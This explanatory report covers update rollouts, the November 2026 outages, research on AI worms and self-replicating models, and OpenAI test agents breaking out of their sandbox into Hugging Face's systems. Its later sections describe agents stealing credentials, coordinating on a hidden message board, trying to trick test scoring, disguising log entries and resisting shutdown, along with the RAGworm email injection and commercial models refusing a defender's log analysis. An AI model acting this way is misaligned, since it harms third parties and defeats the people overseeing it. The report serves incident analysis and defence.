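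Withdrawing the update spared machines that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes, but it did not repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart, before they could fetch a corrected file. Administrators had to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, usually one machine at a time. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

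Containment therefore took 78 minutes and remediation about ten days, although CrowdStrike reports that customers restored many systems within hours. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so having 99 per cent back online is close to a full recovery. That figure covers only machines, not the time airlines, banks and hospitals needed to catch up on their work.

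### How long to wait between stages

A vendor that tries an update on a few machines first can stop before a fault reaches the rest, but the rest stay unprotected while it waits. Suppose a vendor protects 10 million machines, and a worm has infected 10,000 of them by the time an update against it is ready. The vendor can send the update to every machine at once, or it can start with 1 per cent of machines, then go to 10 per cent, then all of them, pausing after each of the first two steps.

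In this model, the update protects healthy machines immediately but does not clean infected ones. A faulty update crashes every machine that receives it, and the vendor notices during the first pause. The epidemic equation, with protected machines removed from the worm's targets, gives the number of infections by the time the last group gets a working update. The slower worm in the table doubles every 1.2 hours, like WannaCry, and the faster one has Code Red's contact rate of 1.8 per hour.

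| Length of each pause | Machines crashed if the update is faulty | Machines infected by the slower worm if it works | Machines infected by the faster worm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 minutes | 100,000 | 13,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 30,000 | 291,000 |
| 4 hours | 100,000 | 727,000 | 9.5 million |

Pausing for 15 minutes between stages makes little difference against either worm. With four-hour pauses, the update comes too late to help much against the faster one. A worm as fast as Slammer would leave no time for stages, because even two one-minute pauses would let it infect 6.9 million machines.

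Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty. One-hour pauses allow 281,000 extra infections by the faster worm, but prevent 9.9 million crashes when the update is faulty. If a crash and an infection do equal harm, these pauses reduce total harm when more than about one update in 35 is that bad. For 15-minute pauses, the threshold is one in 740.

Few vendors make such serious mistakes that often, so during an outbreak of this kind it may be right to send an update to everyone at once. But most updates are not responses to an outbreak. CrowdStrike released the rules of 19 July to collect data on possible new methods of attack, and a few hours' delay would probably have done its customers almost no harm. If only one update in 1,000 is needed against a worm that is already spreading, one-hour pauses are worthwhile even if only one update in 35,000 is faulty. A vendor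 could therefore keep an immediate channel for emergencies and send everything else in stages.

The table assumes that the vendor notices the fault during the first pause, which favors staged release. If the fault appears only during the second pause, 1 million machines crash.

### False alarms on one machine and on all of them

Automatic isolation carries a similar risk. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and its security software wrongly isolates each of them about once in 1,000 days. That makes ten false alarms a day, which the staff can check and reverse. If the vendor sends out a rule that wrongly flags a common program as malware, the software may isolate all 10,000 machines within minutes. The company can't predict this from its average rate of false alarms, because one faulty rule sets off all the alarms together.

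The company could require a person's approval once the software has isolated 200 machines in an hour. A worm that started from one machine and had Code Red's contact rate would reach that limit only in its fourth hour, even if nothing slowed it. If isolation worked early on, the limit would not delay the response. If the worm was still spreading after three hours, though, the software would have to stop while someone worked out whether it was reacting to a worm or to a faulty rule.

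### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the count and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It also began testing every new rule before release and sending rules out in stages, starting with a small trial group. After each stage, it waits and collects data, then continues the rollout or withdraws the rule. Two outside companies started reviewing the sensor's code.

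Customers can now decide when and where to install new rules, which leaves part of the trade-off to them. A customer who waits a day will avoid most faults like the one in July, but will have no protection during that day against whatever the rule detects. CrowdStrike offers release notes to help customers decide.

The fault did so much damage because the sensor runs in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike argues that security products need to run there to see what the whole machine is doing and to start before malware does, and that Windows could not yet support a strong product that ran elsewhere. In November 2024 Microsoft announced a feature for remotely repairing machines that cannot start, and said it would require security vendors to release updates gradually. In 2025 it began testing a way for vendors to run their products outside the core, where a crash should stop the security program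 but not the machine.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) linked them partly to AI. AI tools are finding many new flaws, organisations are racing to patch them, and the patches can themselves cause failures.

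| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 November | Microsoft | Email and other online services | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departures across the country, for over four hours | A router upgrade |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
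| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

Officials gave specifics only about the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart, and that this had happened at the NSA. The alert concerned PHP2Shell, the flaws for which Calif had used AI to build working attacks. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same cause. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency itself mentioned only maintenance. The outage came 27 days after the PHP patch was released, so it is unclear whether the patching was rushed. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears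 fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

Clayton said of the series as a whole that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at the same time, and that some systems did not restart as expected. Clayton also said that AI had made flaws quicker to find, in remarks reprinted in Conservative HQ's *No Indication of a Cyberattack*. These remarks tie only the NSA's outage to a particular patch. *Rubio insists ‘zero evidence’ that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked* (Nava, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the incidents had separate causes and declined to speculate when reporters asked about AI's role. Senator Mark Warner made the strongest connection between AI and the outages, saying that AI's speed in finding flaws was creating enormous pressure to patch everything at once, but he also said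 that the incidents still needed investigation. Clayton and Rubio both said they had seen no sign of an attack behind the outages.

The organisations' explanations fit Clayton's general account only loosely. The FAA and Apple were changing live systems, but neither described the change as a security patch. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and did not explain the purpose of the defective network fix.

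Microsoft's outage also shows a limit of staged release. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had introduced the defect in July. It caused no widespread failure until 12 November, when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating limits. Pauses of hours or even weeks between stages would not have exposed the defect. Customers had trouble for almost 24 hours, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

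### Switching off to be safe

Some of the disruption around PHP2Shell was deliberate. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* on 21 October, the day of the patch, that hundreds of websites had gone offline over the flaws. One security company had seen attempts to use the flaws but no successes. Successful attacks were confirmed six days later, and Jones notes that security researchers had been criticized by then because the attacks they warned of were slow to appear. In hindsight, many owners had time to test the patch before installing it, but they could not have known that on 21 October.

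A filter can provide such time. At 03:02 UTC that day, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began blocking requests that matched the attacks, according to Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*. Such content filtering leaves the flaw in place. But if a filter blocks legitimate visitors, Cloudflare can remove it without touching the websites, whereas if a patch stops a server from restarting, someone may need to repair the server on site.

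Many organisations used to leave the testing to others. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) describes routinely letting patches "bake in" as chief information officer of Chicago, waiting to see whether they broke anything elsewhere. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, thinks waiting is now too risky for organisations. The practice also depends on other people installing the patch early, because if everyone waits a week, the faults appear a week later.

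The number of fixes makes it riskier both to delay installing them and to rush. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026. If one fix in 10,000 disabled an important system, an organisation that installed them all would have about a 10 per cent chance of an outage that month. Francis (2026) reports in *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* that Clayton expects more interruptions.

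## The University of Toronto AI worm, 2026: attacks composed for each target

In June 2026, Jonas Guan of the University of Toronto and five co-authors described a worm that plans a separate attack on each machine, so no single patch stops it. They built it to find out whether a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor could keep a worm going, and they tested it on an isolated network.

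### Seven days on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model published in 2025, without retraining it. Small models like this one lose track of long tasks and often write faulty code, so the researchers added ordinary software that stored what each copy had learned, checked new plans against earlier failures and supplied reference material when relevant. They argue that earlier tests underrated small models by running them without such support.

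The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers and devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry and NotPetya used, and others were mistakes that no vendor can patch, such as using the same password on several machines. The worm started on one machine, with no information about the others and no human help. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

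| After seven days | Average of 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm had administrator access | 23.1 |
| Machines to which it had copied itself | 20.4 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 |

The worm thus took control of 70 per cent of the machines. (The paper's text says 73.8 per cent, which does not match its own count.)

The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of individual attempts but gained administrator access in only 44 per cent. In two thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable method but written faulty code to carry it out. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy of itself 88 per cent of the time, helped by tools the researchers had written for that step.

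Repeated attempts made up for these failures, because when one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could attack it later with a different plan. If each attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82 per cent of the time. In practice, some machines were much harder to compromise than others, and about ten were still uncompromised after a week.

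Such a worm also needs to retry in order to spread at all. An average attempt produced 0.39 new copies (88 per cent of 44 per cent), so each copy needed about three attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. If defenders cut off every copy after two attempts, the outbreak would die out. Slammer's copies made 4,000 attempts a second, so defenders could not have cut them off in time.

### One patch, one missed copy

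Nearly every machine had a different weakness, so a patch for any one flaw would have protected only one or two machines, whereas with Code Red, one patch protected everyone who installed it. However, nobody patched anything during the runs, so it is unknown how often the worm would have found a second way into a machine after the first was patched.

The worm relies on published flaws and common mistakes, so its builders also did not have to develop an exploit like EternalBlue. According to Guan and colleagues, most real attacks rely on the same weaknesses.

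No vendor can switch off a model that runs on captured processors, but the worm's dependence on those processors is a weakness. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a graphics processor large enough to run the model, and copies of the worm on the others had to send their queries to a model elsewhere. In principle, defenders could stop the remaining copies from planning by disconnecting those five machines and blocking contact with infected machines outside the network, but nobody has tested this.

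In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they mistakenly packed a file of the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second outbreak. Changing the passwords would have been as important as finding the last copy.

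Stopping the program may not be enough on a single machine either. In two runs, a copy set its machine to restart it if anyone shut it down, without being asked to. Copies also edited their own code, in some cases to remove a machine from a list of forbidden targets so they could attack it. The barriers that kept the worm inside the laboratory held because they ran outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

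### Flaws published after the model's training

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts on them, or 61 per cent. The rates for the individual flaws ranged from 13 of 27 attempts to 15 of 17.

The worm could look up public advisories while it ran, so it did not have to work these attacks out from nothing. For two of the flaws, a single document with published attack instructions was enough. Its task was to make known instructions work on a particular machine, which is much easier than deriving an attack from a patch, as Mythos Preview did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

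Human attackers were using one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure. Guan and colleagues expect that a worm could add new flaws to its library within hours, but they did not time this step. After release, someone would have to keep the library up to date, or the worm would have to do it itself.

### How the test differed from a real network

Every machine on the test network was vulnerable. On a real network, a worm would spend much of its time attacking machines it could not infect. If only one machine in five were vulnerable and the worm chose targets at random, about 9 per cent of attempts would succeed instead of 44 per cent, and each new infection would take five times as many attempts.

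The network was also flat, meaning every machine could contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case. Many companies divide their networks so that, for instance, an infected office computer cannot reach the servers.

The experiment had no antivirus program, intrusion detection or active firewall, and nobody was responding to the attack, which made the test too easy for the worm. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, which would have made it easier to detect. It left regular traces that monitoring software could look for, such as the same passwords turning up on machine after machine. A criminal's worm could use its model to hide as well as to attack. Because the test left out both defences and concealment, it gives no estimate of how long detection would take.

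The timings are also less realistic because the 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors outside the test network, which let each run send about ten requests to the model at once from the first hour. A worm that began with a single captured processor could send perhaps three to six, so it would probably start more slowly. Later, the shared pool may have slowed the worm, because capturing another machine with a graphics processor added no capacity. This may be why infections rose at a steady rate and then levelled off, instead of doubling at regular intervals at first, as they do in the epidemic equation.

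In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords, and it installed its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The model needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and comparable processors cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre processors, most with enough memory, were sold in four years. Few are likely to be in ordinary office networks.

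### Five days to reach half the network

The worm took about five days to reach half of the machines, or one new machine every seven hours. Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of its victims in ten minutes. The Toronto worm is slow because it queries its model hundreds of times for each target to examine the machine, plan, write code and work out what went wrong. This slow pace gives people time to investigate an alert and discuss what to do.

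Faster processors, more efficient models and more accurate code would all shorten the five days. If 88 per cent of attempts succeeded instead of 44 per cent, the worm would need half as many for each victim. Stolen passwords shorten the work even more, as the accidental run showed, because a copy that can log in has little left to work out.

Another laboratory has already recorded a much faster sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to start a model on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States, installed a complete copy of itself there and started the copy, which did the same to a server in Finland. The copy in Finland then took over one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

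The conditions were easier than in Toronto. Each copy had only one target and did not have to search for it. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences. The 54 minutes come from one successful sequence and are not an average.

### Models that copy themselves

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 experiments. They counted a run as successful if the model broke into a server and the copy it installed there answered questions. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the files of their Claude and GPT models on their own servers, so those models had to install the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves.

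| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | | 25 | 0 | 0% |
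| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rates rose steeply within a year. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one processor, matched GPT-5.4. The rates exclude refusals, and some models refused often, including Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. Refusals by an open-weight model offer little protection, because an attacker can reword the request or retry as often as necessary.

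Copies succeeded less often than the original. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, though the targets also differed. At those rates, a worm would complete all three steps about once in 1,000 tries if it made only one attempt at each, so it would need to make repeated attempts, as the Toronto worm did.

Earlier studies had tested the parts separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on a new machine. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, although the models managed many of the parts and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues summarise another group's 2025 report that an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the target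 machine.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

All these experiments measured whether a model can copy itself when told to. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so unasked. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure.

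### Worms made of text

A worm can also spread between AI systems without taking over a machine. Guan and colleagues describe RAGworm, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in 2025. RAGworm is text in an email, written for the AI assistant that handles the recipient's mail. The assistant stores the email, retrieves it as background for a later reply, and follows its instructions to include the same text in what it sends, which passes the text to the next assistant.

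The Toronto worm uses a model to plan its attacks, whereas a worm that spreads only through messages sent by AI assistants infects the model itself. Its speed depends on how much the assistants may send without a person's approval. It is easier to stop centrally than the Toronto worm, because whoever runs the assistants can filter the text for all their users at once. But a filter that matches exact wording would miss a reworded version, just as antivirus signatures missed repacked copies of Storm.

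### Small models on cheap devices

The Toronto worm needs an expensive processor, which limits where it can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether smaller models could run without one. They suggest that small models may be "months away" from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

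In one experiment, 15 connected Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, ran a model divided among them. The model had 26 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training; the largest models are thought to have trillions. The boxes generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a worm that consulted the model 300 times and generated 200 tokens each time would need about 43 hours for a single target. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of infected devices would take days to double.

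In another test, a nine-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Unlike ordinary malware, a worm using such a model could therefore adapt to a device its author had never seen. It could also learn as it spread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent.

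No small model completed the whole cycle of finding a machine, copying itself there and starting the copy. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so and reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

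Slow spread would help defenders only if somebody were watching the devices. Few people monitor a television box. Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker after six years, although most of their owners could have removed it with a free tool.

### How near the threat is

Several experts thought Anthropic's warning was overdone. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own test software had started the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still had not demonstrated what its headline suggested. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo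 of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the report more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when models acquire such abilities.

Kurtzer's first two points matter for the fear that a model might escape on its own, but much less for malware, since a criminal would start the program and tell it to spread. The open machines are a more serious weakness. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success against real devices. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. So even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on schedule, it will have passed only this simplified test. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes the report's admission that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

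Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on a cheap home computer. It was allowed to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of them and did not exist. A model with nine or 26 billion parameters makes fewer such mistakes, but copying a worm takes many consecutive steps, and Anthropic's small models failed because they made mistakes in combining the steps.

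The Toronto and Palisade experiments answer part of the criticism, because the models themselves broke into the machines. But they needed processors that few households or small offices own, and they also faced no defences. A worm like Toronto's is therefore possible now wherever suitable processors and poorly maintained machines share a network, while one that runs on television boxes would still need more reliable small models.

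## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026: alerts, decisions and delays

Nobody tried to stop the models in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, but in July 2026 two security teams had to try to stop AI agents that OpenAI was testing, after the agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers was small. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

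OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of the main events, many to the minute. Together with Hugging Face's records, it shows how long each stage took. Times are in UTC.

| From | To | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access, about 26 May | First security alert, 27 June | About a month | Nobody escalated the observation |
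| First alert | OpenAI shuts down the affected server, 5 July | 8 days | Decision not to stop the test |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | A day at most | The repair closed only known routes |
| Agents reach the internet | They obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours | No detection at OpenAI |
| First internal data | Last recorded action, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 9½ hours | Hugging Face's alerts had too low a priority |
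| Last recorded action | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours | No detection at OpenAI |
| That alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Investigation and decision |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | OpenAI connects it with its own agents, 20 July | 4 days | Slow contact between the companies |

The last interval overlaps with the two before it.

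### The alert of 27 June

In May, agents in separate training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had also used the server to reach the internet, which they were not allowed to do. An internal team noticed examples of both at about that time.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected probing of the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

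Detection had therefore worked within about a day, and the investigation had uncovered much of what was happening, but the responders misjudged what it meant. OpenAI has not explained their advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so responders can easily dismiss an alert about it as expected.

The test went on for another week, until the agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. Without the outage, the agents might have kept their access longer.

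### Restarting the intruder

Responders had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They had removed a shared password and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way to reach the internet.

The intruder was OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI restarted it inside the repaired network. Closing the flaw therefore gave less protection than it would after an ordinary break-in, where it keeps the intruder out until he finds another one. The model that later led the attack had been trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. The rebuild erased the board, but the agents set up a new one on 8 July.

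The managers in charge of the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The on-call staff had found it eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents use it in May. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. When OpenAI stopped it on 5 July, the tests were offline for only about two days, and an equally short stop in June could have ended the same way. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests off until someone understood why the agents were behaving as they were, or at least monitor them much more closely after restarting.

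### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI already had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. On 9 July agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level control across several groups of servers.

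The alert of 19 July instead concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. By then, agents had taken full control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One of the models active that day had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it used key material that earlier agents had left in storage to gain administrator access. Shutting down only the models that attacked Hugging Face would therefore not have removed the danger.

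OpenAI began stopping the agents 11 days and 17½ hours after they first accessed the internet on 8 July, and 98 per cent of that time passed before the alert.

A developer can turn off its own model, but it first has to find every running copy. OpenAI owned the models and the machines they ran on, yet it took several more days to switch everything off. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because that version carried little traffic.

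### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected the signals that exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recorded action was on that Monday, so this would put the detection on Saturday 11 July.

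Both accounts could be true if software noticed something on Saturday and people recognised it as an intrusion on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or pieced them together. Hugging Face's list of subsequent improvements includes alerting that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which also suggests that the weekend caused part of the delay.

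The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the agents obtained their first internal data, when the security team had already cut off network access. Hugging Face then replaced the stolen credentials and, according to the training organisation SANS, rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, but it had an easier judgement to make. An unknown program taking over its servers was plainly an attack, whereas OpenAI's staff had to decide when a hacking test had gone too far. Hugging Face's containment protected only its own systems, and the agents remained active inside OpenAI for six more days.

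OpenAI's difficulties also fell on weekends. The first alert came on a Saturday, the server failed on the evening of the 4 July holiday, and the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. It is not known whether fewer or less experienced people were on duty. But automated tests run through the weekend, so a company that relies on weekday staff to judge alerts can lose two days before anyone examines them closely.

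### When commercial models refuse to help the defender

Hugging Face's investigators had to analyse about 17,600 recorded actions, including 7,677 from 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. They first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

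The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that this kind of analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The analysis mattered for the clean-up because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Replacing only those secrets would have left the rest usable.

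Detection did not depend on the blocked models. Hugging Face has not said how long the switch took, so it is unclear how much time the refusals added. A company without the hardware or staff to run a large open-weight model would presumably have faced a longer delay.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident, but it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models. Alternatively, a provider can vet defenders in advance. OpenAI runs a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. On 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to the programme.

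### Two companies with halves of the same evidence

Hugging Face informed law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Nothing about the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and it told OpenAI that it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI searched its own systems and had the explanation within a day. On 21 July it announced its part in the attack.

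It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name or understood its significance. If it already had the name on 17 July, comparing findings that day could have exposed the agents three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, but earlier exposure could have stopped the agents before they took over part of OpenAI's network on 19 July.

OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to a Reuters report that Paganini (2026) quotes in Security Affairs, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with both accounts, because its own monitoring raised the alert, but almost six days after the last recorded action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

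### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires software to check its models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. This applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two that attacked Hugging Face. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something worrying, and the most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

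The new rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the test would have had to pause unless the alert was clearly false, and the responders had already established that it was not. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours would count as severe.

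OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. Specifying who may approve a restart addresses the decision of 7 July. The company is also building tools that can halt all tests of one kind at once and stop them automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. A page one day before the breach would still have come too late for Modal's customer, whose application the agents had entered 44 hours before they got data from Hugging Face.

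An early warning would be necessary because the agents shared what they found. On 11 July, they posted the first stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining internal data. If that theft had triggered the first warning, a notification after 30 minutes and a decision 30 minutes later would have come too late to keep the credentials from other agents.

### What outsiders could check

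METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and without payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises their findings:

- About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
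- More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message on 8 July.
- Once one agent had found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.
- GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and an unreleased research model for most of the rest.

At that speed, isolating agents one at a time would have achieved little unless responders also closed the message board. Contrary to the common account of the motive, the investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some agents tried to disguise their actions in the records, but the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts.

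METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, so they did not examine why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). More may come out through Alabama's attorney general, whose office has subpoenaed OpenAI (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

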